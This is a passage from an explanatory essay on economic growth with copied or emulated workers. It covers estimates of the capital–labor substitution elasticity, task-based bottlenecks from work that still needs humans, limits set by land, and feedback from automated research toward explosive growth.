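| 1 | 0.48 (15 years) | 2.2 (21 months) | no limit |

The last column is a ceiling on growth. When copies cost nothing, all capital is ordinary capital, and producers put as many workers on it as they can use. Setting c to zero in the formula gives

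B = 1/9 × 3^(1/(1 − σ))

for any σ below 1. At a σ of zero, extra workers are useless and each unit of equipment produces a third of a unit a year, as it does today. At 0.5, unlimited labor triples what the equipment can produce. At 0.7 it multiplies output thirteenfold. Only at a σ of 1 or more can cheaper copies always make the economy grow faster.

How close an economy gets to its ceiling also depends on σ. When σ is 0.5, copies that cost about 0.4 years' wages bring the economy halfway there. When σ is 0.7, they must cost less than three days' wages to do the same, so the ten-month doubling time describes an economy where workers are extremely cheap.

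By contrast, σ has only a modest effect on whether growth lasts. At a saving rate of 20 percent, lasting growth requires c to be below 1.5 if σ is zero, below 2.25 if σ is 0.5, and below about 2.7 in the Cobb-Douglas case. A rough estimate of σ is therefore enough to judge whether a copied workforce could keep an economy growing, but predicting that output will double every year requires a much more precise one.

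### Estimates of σ

Measuring σ is difficult because wages and technology change together. If firms install more machines over a decade in which wages rise, the firms may be responding to the higher wages, or new technology may have made the machines more useful at any wage. Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved in 1978 that national records of output, inputs and pay are not enough to separate the two explanations. Researchers also have to make assumptions about technology or find price differences unrelated to it.

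Another problem is that firms take years to replace equipment, so their first response to a price change is smaller than their eventual one. Chirinko describes this as a tension between the short-run data available and the long-run quantity that growth models need. One method is to divide firms' records into an early and a late period, average each, and compare the change in firms' capital per unit of output with the change in what capital cost them. On one set of American firms, this gave a σ of 0.40, while two other long-run methods gave 0.52 and 0.54. Chirinko judged that the evidence across the literature pointed to a σ between 0.40 and 0.60.

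Chirinko and Mallick's 2017 working paper, *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model*, filters short-lived fluctuations out of the data. Its preferred estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital is 0.40, and it finds that leaving the fluctuations in would have lowered that estimate by 40 to 70 percent.

Computers are an exception. Studies in Chirinko's survey found elasticities of 1.59 for investment in computers in the United States and 1.33 in Britain, against 0.18 and 0.32 for all investment. This may be because computers take over some of the work that people did. If so, these figures partly measure the replacement of workers and are weaker evidence of how much equipment workers need.

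Another way to estimate σ is to use local differences in pay. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) uses the US Census of Manufactures, which covers more than 180,000 plants, to compare similar plants in places with different wages. The paper assumes that equipment costs the same everywhere, so it can estimate σ from how plants' division of spending between capital and labor varies with local wages. Local wage gaps last for decades, which gives plants time to adjust. The estimates for individual plants fall between 0.3 and 0.5.

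However, better local technology might itself cause high wages. To check, the two economists isolated the part of the wage differences that came from unrelated causes, such as a pleasant climate, which makes people willing to work for less. The resulting estimates ranged from 0.3 to 0.6.

An economy can also substitute capital for labor without any plant changing its methods. When wages rise, plants that use little labor can undercut the others and gain customers. Oberfield and Raval calculate an industry's elasticity as a weighted average of substitution within plants and this movement of business between them. In 1987 the average plant had an elasticity of 0.43 and the response of business to costs was 2.9. The second figure gets a weight of only about 0.1, because plants in the same industry use fairly similar proportions of capital and labor:

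0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.68

For manufacturing as a whole, Oberfield and Raval put σ between 0.5 and 0.7. When they allowed for plants opening and closing, they got an average range of 0.35 to 0.65.

In the largest review of the evidence, Gechert and colleagues arrived at a lower average σ of 0.5. The 3,186 estimates they collected from 121 studies averaged 0.9, close enough to 1 to make the Cobb-Douglas function look reasonable, but suspiciously few of the estimates were low. Imprecise estimates should be too low as often as they are too high. But researchers tend to discard a negative σ because it makes no sense, while they publish a value that is too high by the same amount because it looks plausible. The less precise published estimates were indeed higher. Gechert and colleagues got 0.5 by extrapolating this pattern to a study with no error.

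The economists then gave more weight to methods they considered better, mainly comparing industries instead of countries and using information on how firms' demand for capital responds to its cost. That reduced the figure to 0.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval reaching 0.6. They acknowledge that the choice of best methods is subjective. Their estimate of 0.5, from the correction for selective publication, is more robust because it depends less on such judgments.

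Some prominent economists have argued for values above 1. Oberfield and Raval cite an estimate of 1.25 by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who compared countries, and a range of 1.3 to 1.6 from Thomas Piketty. Gechert and colleagues found that comparing countries pushes estimates up, and most other estimates are well below 1.

The next table translates the main estimates into ceilings for the baseline economy, again with 20 percent saving and free copies.

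| Source | σ | Highest possible B | Highest possible growth (continuous rate per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues, preferred methods | 0.3 | 0.53 | 5.7% |
| Gechert and colleagues, corrected for publication only | 0.5 | 1.0 | 15% |
| Chirinko | 0.4–0.6 | 0.69–1.7 | 8.9–30% |
| Oberfield and Raval, manufacturing | 0.5–0.7 | 1.0–4.3 | 15–82% |

At 0.3, the economy can never double in less than twelve years, while at 0.7 it might double in ten months. Economists ordinarily disagree by this much, and for most purposes the gap matters less. It also matters much less here when copies are expensive. At a c of 1, the same two values give doubling times of 49 and 22 years.

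### From small wage changes to a collapse in the cost of labor

All these estimates come from modest price differences, whereas labor becomes nine times cheaper relative to equipment when c = 1, and ninety times cheaper when c = 0.1. The CES function holds σ constant over that whole range, which the measurements cannot confirm. Oberfield and Raval write that their aggregate elasticity describes the response to a price change only "to a first order," and they do not derive a production function from it.

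How much extra workers add to output depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital. Suppose ninety carpenters share the tools and floor space that one carpenter uses today. In the Cobb-Douglas case (σ = 1), they produce twenty times as much as he does. At a σ of 0.7 they produce about seven times as much, and at 0.5 just under three times. The last figure is easy to believe, since three shifts could use the same tools around the clock, but a twentyfold increase would require a very different way of doing carpentry.

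The value of σ might fall as labor gets cheaper, because some equipment has no labor-intensive alternative. A larger crew cannot push more current through a power cable, for example. Once producers have made the easy substitutions, the remaining equipment may be mostly of this kind. The economy would then behave more and more as if σ were zero, and growth would level off below the ceilings in the table.

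By contrast, an earlier version of the manufacturing study, Oberfield and Raval (2014), also titled *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, found a substantially higher elasticity in less-developed countries. Labor is cheap there, so these economies may be a better guide than the United States to a world of cheap copied labor. But they differ from rich countries in many other ways, and their wages relative to the cost of equipment are still far above a ninetieth of the American level.

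Inventions would also make production more flexible. When one input becomes abundant, the market for technology that makes good use of it grows. In the 2021 paper, Oberfield and Raval show that if σ is below 1 with existing technology, its long-run value, which includes this effect, lies between that value and 1. Cheap copies would encourage engineers to design factories with many workers and little equipment, which they have had little reason to do while wages were rising.

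Such a shift could matter a great deal because the ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1. At a σ of 0.9, the ceiling is 6,561 units of output a year per unit of capital. That is absurd as a prediction and shows how unreliable the formula is so far from the data. At the same σ, copies with a c of 0.1 give a B of only 1.8. Estimates for moderately cheap copies are therefore more credible than the ceilings, though they rest on the same extrapolation.

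### Substitution industry by industry

A single σ for the whole economy also hides differences between industries. A steel mill and a law office combine labor and equipment differently, and they buy from each other. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has tried to include these links in his 2026 series on an AI-driven industrial explosion, the source of the one-year doubling time mentioned earlier. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed him about his work in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* Binder starts from US data for 2017 that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others.

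In his first calculation, Binder replaced each industry's workers with robots and computers but kept its methods the same, which corresponds to a σ of zero. He then gave each industry a CES function for labor and equipment, calibrated to its use of both in 2017. In this model, robots and computers do a worker's job for roughly 8 percent of the present wage, so every industry has a reason to use more labor and less equipment.

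The rental cost of robots and computers, and so the price of labor, depends on how fast the economy grows. Robots and computers are capital, and faster growth makes it more costly to tie capital up in them instead of in something else. The growth rate in turn depends on the methods that industries choose, and those methods depend on the rental cost. Binder solves for the rental cost, growth rate and methods together by starting with a guess and repeating the calculation until the numbers stop changing.

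At his central value of σ, half the industries cut their equipment per unit of output by more than half, and half of them more than double the robots and computers that do their work. The changes are similar in scale in the baseline economy, where with σ at 0.5 and c at 0.1, equipment per unit of output falls by 60 percent and the labor needed almost quadruples.

The effect on growth is smaller than one might expect from these changes. Substitution, better management and cheaper, shorter-lived equipment together raise Binder's growth rate by 45 percent, from 0.88 to 1.28 a year, and substitution accounts for only part of that increase. In the baseline economy with a c of 0.1, raising σ from zero to 0.5 doubles output per unit of capital.

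Several features of the industry model make the effect smaller. Binder fixes each industry's purchases of materials and services per unit of output at 2017 levels, so cheap labor cannot reduce them by, for example, sorting scrap more carefully. Robots and computers also take time to build, and an economy that relies on them more heavily loses more growth to these delays. Plants in his model already run at emergency levels before he applies σ, which leaves less to gain from putting more workers on the same machines.

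Binder warns against relying too heavily on the substitution figures, because they extrapolate from estimates based on small wage changes to a collapse in the price of labor. He is more confident about savings that do not depend on σ, such as the office space that a firm without human employees would no longer need.

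## When some work still needs humans

The growth from copied labor described so far depends on copies that can do every job, or at least every job involved in making capital goods. If some work still needs people, the fixed supply of human workers may hold back the whole economy. The effect depends on how much work remains for people and how well producers can manage with less human labor.

### Output as a combination of tasks

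Economists usually study partial automation with a task model. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat output as the result of a great many tasks, some of which machines do and some of which need people. If x is the amount done of each task, as a multiple of today's amount, then

output as a multiple of today's = (average of x^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

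This is the CES function again, with tasks in place of capital and labor. The task elasticity, ε, measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. It is separate from σ, which measures how well equipment replaces labor of any kind. A hospital cannot make up for too little nursing by doing more billing, so ε between those two tasks is close to zero.

Aghion and his co-authors focus on ε below 1, where every task is essential and unlimited amounts of some tasks still produce only finite output. They connect this to the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries that improve quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while services that improve slowly grow. Growth comes to depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve." If machines can do every task, people drop out of the formula and the result is an AK model.

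Physical limits, like a shortage of human labor, could also be a bottleneck. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the 1940s, while the laws of thermodynamics limit the efficiency of power plants. Such limits matter less in an economy that grows by copying. Engineers who cannot make a power plant more efficient can still build another, but they cannot manufacture more biological humans for the work that requires them.

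### If 5 percent of the work needs people

In a simple example, the 100 workers of the baseline economy each do one of 100 equally important tasks. Emulated workers take over 95 of the tasks and become so numerous that the output of those tasks is never scarce. The other 5 tasks still need humans. The 95 displaced workers move to these 5, so each task now has 20 human workers instead of 1, with as much equipment per worker as before.

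If ε is zero, every unit of output requires a fixed amount of each task. The economy can do 20 times as much of the human tasks, so output can rise at most 20-fold.

If ε is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and one divided by output is the average of 1/x. The 95 abundant tasks add nothing to this average. The other 5 add 5/100 × 1/20, or 1/400, so output can rise 400-fold. Moving people into those 5 tasks accounts for a factor of 20. The other factor of 20 comes from using human work more sparingly. For example, copies could prepare each case so thoroughly that a human judge needs to spend only a few minutes on it.

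If ε is 1, output has no ceiling, but growth is slower than with full automation. The combined exponent on reproducible inputs is 0.95, so growth fades very gradually, as in the earlier example with that exponent.

Erdil and Besiroglu derive the general formula. If people must still do a fraction f of the work, the ceiling is (1/f)^(1/(1 − ε)) times the starting level. The table shows this multiple, with the number of doublings in parentheses.

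| Share of present human work that still needs people | ε = 0 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 (1.0) | 2.7 (1.4) | 4 (2.0) |
| 25% | 4 (2.0) | 7.2 (2.9) | 16 (4.0) |
| 10% | 10 (3.3) | 27 (4.7) | 100 (6.6) |
| 5% | 20 (4.3) | 72 (6.2) | 400 (8.6) |
| 1% | 100 (6.6) | 720 (9.5) | 10,000 (13.3) |

These ceilings limit the level of output, but growth can be fast until output reaches them. In the 5 percent case, the first 20-fold increase happens just as it would if copies could do everything, because until then there are more than enough people for the 5 human tasks, and the rest work alongside copies on the other 95. An economy that doubled every year would grow 20-fold in a little over four years, and one that doubled every 15 years would take 65 years.

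After that, with ε at 0.5, growth slows gradually. When copies outnumber people by 100 to 1, output is 87 times its starting level, compared with 101 times under full automation. When they outnumber people by 361 to 1, output is 200 times its starting level. An economy like the c = 1 example, with 20 percent saving, would stop growing soon afterwards, at roughly half the ceiling, because additional copies would no longer produce enough to cover depreciation.

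More equipment for the people doing the human tasks would raise the ceilings somewhat. With σ at 0.5, unlimited equipment lets a given workforce produce 50% more, which raises the 20-fold ceiling to 30-fold and the 400-fold ceiling to 600-fold.

The last few percent of the work matter most. With ε at 0.5, automating the first half of all human work allows two doublings, while reducing the share left to humans from 5 percent to 1 percent allows nearly five more. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that if machines took over the same number of tasks every year, growth would be slow at first and extremely fast towards the end.

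### Evidence from past automation

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a task model to estimate how much of American growth has come from automation. It starts from growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in capital and labor does not explain. In private business, this averaged 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023.

The two economists split this growth into a baseline, which covers people getting better at their tasks and any other general improvement, and a bonus from machines improving faster than people. The bonus applies only to tasks that machines do, so they weight it by capital's share of income, which averaged 35 percent. With ε at 0.3, the baseline was at most −0.1 percent a year, and machines outpaced people by at least 3.6 percentage points a year. These bounds reproduce the total:

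−0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 ≈ 1.2

If businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth, even with machines improving at the same rate. The tasks already automated would have become so cheap that improving them further would hardly have mattered. Something similar has happened with computers. Computing power has grown enormously since around 2000, but the share of private-business income that goes to computer owners has fallen from 4.3 percent to about 3.0 percent.

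The estimates depend heavily on an unusual measurement, for which Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. By its count, machines did 33 percent of private-business tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If automation actually happened half as fast, the lower bound on the machines' lead falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The estimates also depend on ε. Setting it to 0.1 reduces the lost growth from 87 to 57 percent.

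Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 because they regard measured elasticities between capital and labor as upper limits for ε. When wages rose, the firms in those studies could automate more tasks, so they looked more flexible than they would have with a fixed set of automated tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu use such elasticities directly and treat values from 0.45 to 0.87 as plausible for tasks. Jones and Tonetti's argument is a good reason to prefer the lower ceilings in the table.

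The meaning of "5 percent" also depends on how many tasks are already automated. If machines already do 81 percent of all tasks and people do the other 19, then a remaining 5 percent of *all* tasks is about a quarter of the work people do now. With ε at 0.3, the ceiling would be around 7 times today's output instead of 72.

### How long weak links could delay faster growth

Jones and Tonetti project how long tasks that hold back output, which they call "weak links," could delay faster growth. In their projections, automation also speeds up research, which makes growth accelerate. If machines keep gaining on people at the historical 3.6 points a year, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above its old trend, and growth reaches 2.5 percent a year by 2075. For the next 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines eventually take over the last few tasks.

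In a second projection, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which the two economists assume people improve.

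Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, draws the general lesson that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, so the large gains come late. But the dates depend heavily on the assumptions. In the January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti used a task elasticity of 0.5 and projected that output in 2060 would be 19 percent above trend. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor describes a fast scenario with 13 percent growth by 2040, but he expects at least 30 percent, mainly because he thinks automation will happen earlier.

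Damon Binder's industry model replaces every worker with robots and computers. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that tasks only humans can do are a limited obstacle, because workers freed from all the other tasks can do them. If people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. He thinks engineers will probably have automated the remaining tasks by then.

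His ceiling of 20 is conservative about substitution because it assumes an ε of zero. Jones and Tonetti get a much smaller gain when people must always do 5 percent of tasks. With ε at 0.3, output rises only 3.6-fold, because their formula keeps the labor in each remaining task fixed. Moving the freed workers into those tasks multiplies output by another 20, for a total increase of 72-fold.

Yet the same movement of workers drives growth in Jones and Tonetti's historical accounts. They estimate that the share of tasks done by people has shrunk by about 1.7 percent a year since 1950. With ε at 0.3, concentrating a fixed workforce on fewer tasks at that pace makes labor about 2.4 percent more effective each year, close to the 2.3 percent they measure. At that rate, the share would take about 176 years to fall from 100 percent to 5 percent, and the 72-fold increase would look like ordinary growth.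 If emulated workers took over the same tasks in ten years, and factories could build them fast enough, output would double about every 1.6 years.

The forecasts therefore differ mainly because of how many tasks machines take over at once. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that Jones and Tonetti's model has no digital workers whose numbers can grow with investment. Researchers in the model also cannot concentrate on the tasks that are holding output back, because new ideas improve machines in general. Emulation fits the model even less well than AI does, since the first good emulation could do all the cognitive work of the person scanned. The slow projection is reasonable for machines that take over tasks at the historical pace, but it has little bearing on an economy with emulated workers.

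Binder's reply has its own weakness, because freed workers may not be able to do the remaining tasks. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) includes this limit by fixing the number of people with each skill. Suppose only a tenth of the freed workers in the 5 percent example can learn the human tasks. Each of these tasks then has 2.9 workers instead of 20, and the ceiling falls from 20-fold to 2.9-fold, or from 400-fold to 58-fold. Retraining also takes time, and an economy that doubled every year would have about four years to retrain almost everyone.

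### Which work would remain

By assumption, an emulated worker can do any cognitive task the scanned person could, which shortens the usual lists of work that will stay human. Jones and Tonetti's examples include negotiating a delicate business deal, which a copy of a good negotiator could handle, and rewiring a renovated building, which a copy of an electrician would know how to do but would need hands for. They also include looking after a confused dementia patient at night and running a kindergarten class. Both jobs need someone with a body, and families might also insist on a human. Professional sport, another of their examples, depends on customers wanting to watch biological humans.

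Until suitable bodies exist, the lack of physical labor would severely limit output. Jones and Tonetti consider a case where machines become infinitely productive at cognitive work that earns a third of national income, about half of all pay. With ε at 0.3, output rises by only 18 percent. It would rise by 48 percent if the people freed from cognitive work moved into physical jobs, and slightly more than triple if equipment also became unlimited. Emulations without bodies could therefore support fewer than two doublings of output in this model.

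That limit would be permanent only if machines could never do some essential physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* states that, with unlimited computing power, human labor remains necessary if at least one essential physical task is infinitely costly to automate. Binder gives reasons to doubt that such tasks exist. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later built undersea structures and performed surgery by remote control. Amputees farm and weld with two-fingered hooks, which are cruder than today's robot hands.

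This is even better evidence for emulations than for AI, because an emulated electrician would be much like a human operating a robot from another room. The bodies also need not cost much. Binder expects a humanoid robot to cost tens of thousands of dollars if robots are produced in the same volumes as cars. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of labor costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Even if the robot did no more work than one person, its price would be half a year's pay for a worker who earns $60,000, so it would add only 0.5 to the copying cost, c.

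Customers might still prefer human providers after bodies are no longer scarce. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of chess, where programs play better than any human but people still pay to watch human tournaments. They suggest that people might insist on human providers for 5 to 10 percent of present tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks in consumers' preferences is 0.7, output could still rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The share of tasks and the elasticity are both judgments rather than measurements. It is also unclear whether someone who refuses an AI therapist would refuse an emulation of a human one.

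These preferences mostly concern services that people consume, like the human-only services in one case of Hanson's 2001 growth model. Binder mentions babysitting and singing, neither of which is needed to build a factory or a robot. Such preferences could therefore slow the growth of consumption, as in Rebelo's two-sector model, without slowing industrial growth. Gross domestic product might even level off if consumers valued additional manufactured goods less and less compared with human company.

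## Land, new ideas and whether growth accelerates

Even if copies could do every job, production would still need things that nobody can manufacture, such as land, minerals and sunlight. These fixed factors slow growth, because every new factory has to share them with the existing ones. New technology speeds growth up, since a better design can raise output in every factory at once, and more research can produce more designs.

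Whether growth fades, holds steady or accelerates depends on the combined returns to all the inputs that people can increase, as in the earlier comparison of exponents below, at and above one. Fixed factors lower these returns, and research raises them.

### How much land slows growth

Trammell and Korinek add a fixed factor to their model of an automated economy and call it land, as shorthand for natural resources in general. Let W be the amount of land and K the stock of copied workers and ordinary capital in their best proportions. Then

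Y = A × K^0.95 × W^0.05

The exponent on land equals its share of income. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources at under 5 percent and find that it has not risen appreciably.

Since W never changes, output grows at the growth rate of technology plus 0.95 times the growth rate of capital. With a constant saving rate, growth can be steady only if capital and output grow equally fast, so

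growth of output = growth of technology + 0.95 × growth of output

and therefore

growth of output = growth of technology / 0.05

If labor is fixed too, ordinary capital is the only input that investment can increase. Its exponent is about 0.33, so by the same steps, the economy's growth rate is the rate of technology growth divided by 0.67. Technology that improves by 1 percent a year supports growth of 20 percent a year in an economy that can build workers, compared with 1.5 percent in the Solow-Swan model. If technology stops improving, growth eventually stops in both.

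The same technical progress supports growth of 10 percent a year if the land share is 10 percent, and 50 percent a year if the share is 2 percent. The saving rate determines the growth rate of an AK economy, but it does not affect the long-run growth rate once land has any share at all.

### If nothing can replace land

Under the Cobb-Douglas function, producers can always make up for scarce land with enough of everything else, for example by building upwards or mining poorer ores. If the elasticity of substitution between land and the other inputs is below 1, output instead has a ceiling for any given technology. With a starting land share of 5 percent, the ceiling is 20 times the starting level at an elasticity of 0.5, and 160,000 times at 0.8. At an elasticity of zero, output cannot rise unless some land is idle.

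As the economy approaches such a ceiling, landowners' share of income rises toward 100 percent. Output can then grow only as fast as people learn to get more out of each unit of land. If they get 1 percent more each year, output can grow by 1 percent a year instead of 20.

Today's low resource share is weak evidence against this possibility. Trammell and Korinek cite studies in which the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs is often far below 1 over short periods but much higher over long ones. They infer that the resource share may have stayed low only because people kept finding ways to use resources more efficiently. People would have less time to do this in an economy that doubled every year or two.

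Output could still grow a good deal before physical limits matter. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth. Towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold even if each unit always required the same resources. That is enough for growth above 30 percent a year if the transition to full automation takes 20 years or less.

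### Steady technical progress makes an AK economy accelerate

Without a fixed factor, improving technology adds its own growth rate to the economy's and also raises output per unit of capital, so each year's investment adds a larger percentage to the capital stock than the last. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, output per unit of capital doubles every 70 years, and so does the part of growth that comes from investment.

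Aghion and colleagues call this a "Type I" growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Once investment can produce labor, ordinary technical progress is enough to cause a Type I explosion, even if research isn't automated and the pace of invention doesn't increase.

But the acceleration can be slow. The table shows the c = 1 economy with 20 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation, leaving out the human workers.

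| Year | Land share 5%, constant technology | Land share 5%, technology improves 1% a year | No fixed factor, technology improves 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4% | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| 50 | 3.5% | 9.0% | 11.9% |
| 100 | 2.8% | 12.5% | 22% |
| 200 | 2.0% | 17.2% | 67% |
| Limit | 0 | 20% | no limit |

(Growth of output, as a continuous rate per year.)

In the long run, growth is steady in one of the last two columns and accelerates in the other, yet the two are fairly close for the first fifty years. Trammell and Korinek call the difference a technicality when the land share is small. The table also shows how long an economy with ordinary saving takes to approach the 20 percent growth rate. An economy that saved 65 percent of its output would start at about 26 percent a year and slow towards 20.

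### When research grows with the economy

In the model so far, technology improves at a constant rate set from outside. In reality people develop new technology through research, and copied workers could do research too. If a constant share of output goes to research, the number of copied researchers and the equipment in their laboratories grow as fast as the economy.

New ideas also affect what growth is worth to people. If copies only made more of today's products, each person would have far more of the same things. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth would be significantly harder to reach this way if automation could not speed up research. They add that there is still some room for growth without new inventions, because raising everyone in a typical country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output many times over.

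Economists usually describe research with an equation of this form, where R is research effort:

growth rate of A = constant × R^a / A^b

The exponent a measures how much a larger research effort adds to yearly progress. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for the same experiments. The exponent b measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If b is positive, research effort must keep growing for progress to stay steady.

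In steady growth, the numerator and denominator rise at the same rate, so technology grows a/b times as fast as research effort. The ratio a/b is the return to research, q, which is the percentage gain in technology that eventually follows from one percent more research effort.

The condition for explosive growth comes from following one percent of extra research effort around the economy:

1. Technology eventually rises by q percent.
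2. Output rises by q percent directly. It also rises because a richer economy builds more workers and equipment, and the total gain is q divided by the land share.
3. Research effort rises by the same percentage as output.

If the increase in the third step is more than the original one percent, each round is larger than the one before and growth explodes. This happens when

q > land share

When the land share is 5 percent and q is one third, 1 percent more research leads to more than 6 percent more research in the next round.

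Steady growth also becomes impossible, because faster growth speeds up research, which raises growth further. In the economy that grows by 20 percent a year, research effort would also grow by 20 percent a year. With q at 0.32, technology would then improve by 6.4 percent a year instead of 1 percent. That would support growth of 128 percent a year, which would speed up research again. With a fixed workforce and a combined share of two thirds for labor and land, each increase in growth leads to a further increase only about half as large, so the feedback dies out.

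Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same condition in a different form. Growth is explosive when q + d is greater than 1, where d is the combined exponent on the inputs that investment can increase. If q is 0.32, d must exceed 0.68, so growth would still accelerate with fixed factors having a share of up to 32 percent, more than six times the present share of natural resources.

### Estimates of the return to research

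The figure of 0.32 is an estimate for the whole American economy from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues. It means that research effort has had to grow about three times as fast as technology.

Later work suggests a higher value of q. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argued in 2024 that the average ability of researchers fell as a larger share of the population went into research, so headcounts overstate how much research effort has grown. After correcting for this, they estimated q at about three fifths. Trammell and Korinek point out that adding AI researchers doesn't lower average ability in this way, because the AI's owners can run many copies of the most capable model. Similarly, an employer of emulated workers can copy the best scientist available.

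Some fields have much higher returns. The semiconductor research workforce has grown only a fifth as fast as chips have improved, which implies a q of about 5. This estimate is too high if chip makers benefited from discoveries in other industries. For AI software, Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that the computation needed for a given ability has roughly halved every year while the number of researchers grew a little more slowly, which puts q above 1.

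All of these estimates are well above a land share of 5 percent, so the condition holds whichever one is used. A stronger objection is that the research equation might fail when invention is far faster than it has ever been. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which the pace of invention has an upper limit however many researchers there are, perhaps because one experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next. Technology would then improve at a constant maximum rate. An AK economy would still accelerate, but output would not become infinite at a finite date.

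Research may also need information that comes from making and using things. A million copied engineers cannot learn how a new alloy wears over ten years by thinking alone. In Trammell and Korinek's account, progress could depend more on the growth of the whole economy than on the number of researchers. This weakens predictions of a sudden leap from automated research alone. The need for practical experience is less of a problem for an economy that is also multiplying its factories. One version of Hanson's 2001 growth model is based on this kind of learning from production.

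Incentives could also slow research. An inventor profits only until somebody else finds a better method. If inventions came faster and faster, each inventor would profit for less and less time, and investors might stop paying for research. Aghion and colleagues construct an example in which machines do one stage of research and people do the next. In the example, faster progress in the first stage reduces the reward for the second, and growth can taper off.

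### Automating only research, or only part of it

The feedback loop passes through research and production, and the two contribute differently. Aghion and colleagues begin with an economy where people make all the goods and machines do some of the research. Their results depend on the task elasticity, ε, within research:

- If ε is below 1, automating a further share of research tasks once usually raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. The remaining human researchers become the bottleneck.
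- If ε is exactly 1, the same one-time change raises growth permanently.
- If ε is above 1, research does not need people, and accumulating capital is enough for explosive growth under fairly general conditions.
- If ε is below 1 but machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year, growth is permanently faster even with a fixed number of researchers, because they can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

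When machines do all the research, output becomes infinite in finite time if existing technology makes further discoveries easier. This requires q, the return to research, to be above 1, because production still needs a fixed human workforce. Aghion and his co-authors note that the evidence instead shows ideas becoming harder to find on average. An AI might cope better than people with the amount a researcher has to learn, but if good ideas are running out, replacing human researchers with AI would not increase the number left to find.

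Automated research therefore does not produce an explosion on its own when q is one third. Trammell and Korinek calculate that it would raise long-run technology growth from one third to one half of the rate of population growth. It could still cause a large temporary surge. They estimate that, with software as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million automated researchers, roughly the number of people doing research worldwide. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months.

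Automated production matters more because it removes the largest fixed factor. If copies do all production work and the land share is 5 percent, the loop can be explosive even when people still do most of the research. With ε at 1 and q at 0.32, the loop is explosive if copies and equipment account for more than about 16 percent of research effort.

Explosive growth is possible even when neither sector is fully automated, as long as ε is 1. Aghion and colleagues multiply two figures: how much output and capital eventually rise when technology improves by one percent, and how much technology rises when capital grows by one percent. Growth is explosive if the product is above 1. In the baseline economy with land, the product passes 1 when copies and equipment have a share of about 79 percent in both research and the non-land part of production. With Ekerdt and Wu's higher estimate of q, the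 threshold is about 65 percent. With ε below 1, no share below 100 percent is enough, because the work left to people eventually limits growth.

The published proof of this condition contained an error, which Trammell found and repaired. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) presents a shorter proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The proof replaces capital and technology with powers of themselves, chosen to remove diminishing returns from each equation. The yearly increase in each new variable then depends on a power of the other. If the product of the two exponents is above 1, both variables reach infinity in finite time. Depreciation does not change this threshold, because it rises only in proportion to the new capital variable, while the feedback between the two variables eventually rises faster.

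### Infinite output in finite time

Infinitely many doublings can fit into a finite period if each takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before. If the first takes 10 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total never exceeds 20 years.

In the economy with copied labor and land, the shortening is less dramatic. From Erdil and Besiroglu's equations, the growth rate is eventually proportional to output raised to the power

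(q + d − 1) / (1/b + d)

With q at 0.32, d at 0.95 and a equal to 1, this power is about 0.21. Each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 16 percent, so the next doubling takes about 14 percent less time. If one doubling takes ten years, the equations imply that output becomes infinite about 73 years after the start of that doubling.

The timing is much less certain than the direction. Trammell and Korinek note that Bloom and his colleagues estimated only the ratio of a to b and could not tell whether both are large or both small. If a is 0.1 instead of 1 and q stays the same, the date when the model reaches infinity moves from 73 years away to about 230. So two economies can both meet the condition for explosive growth but accelerate at very different speeds.

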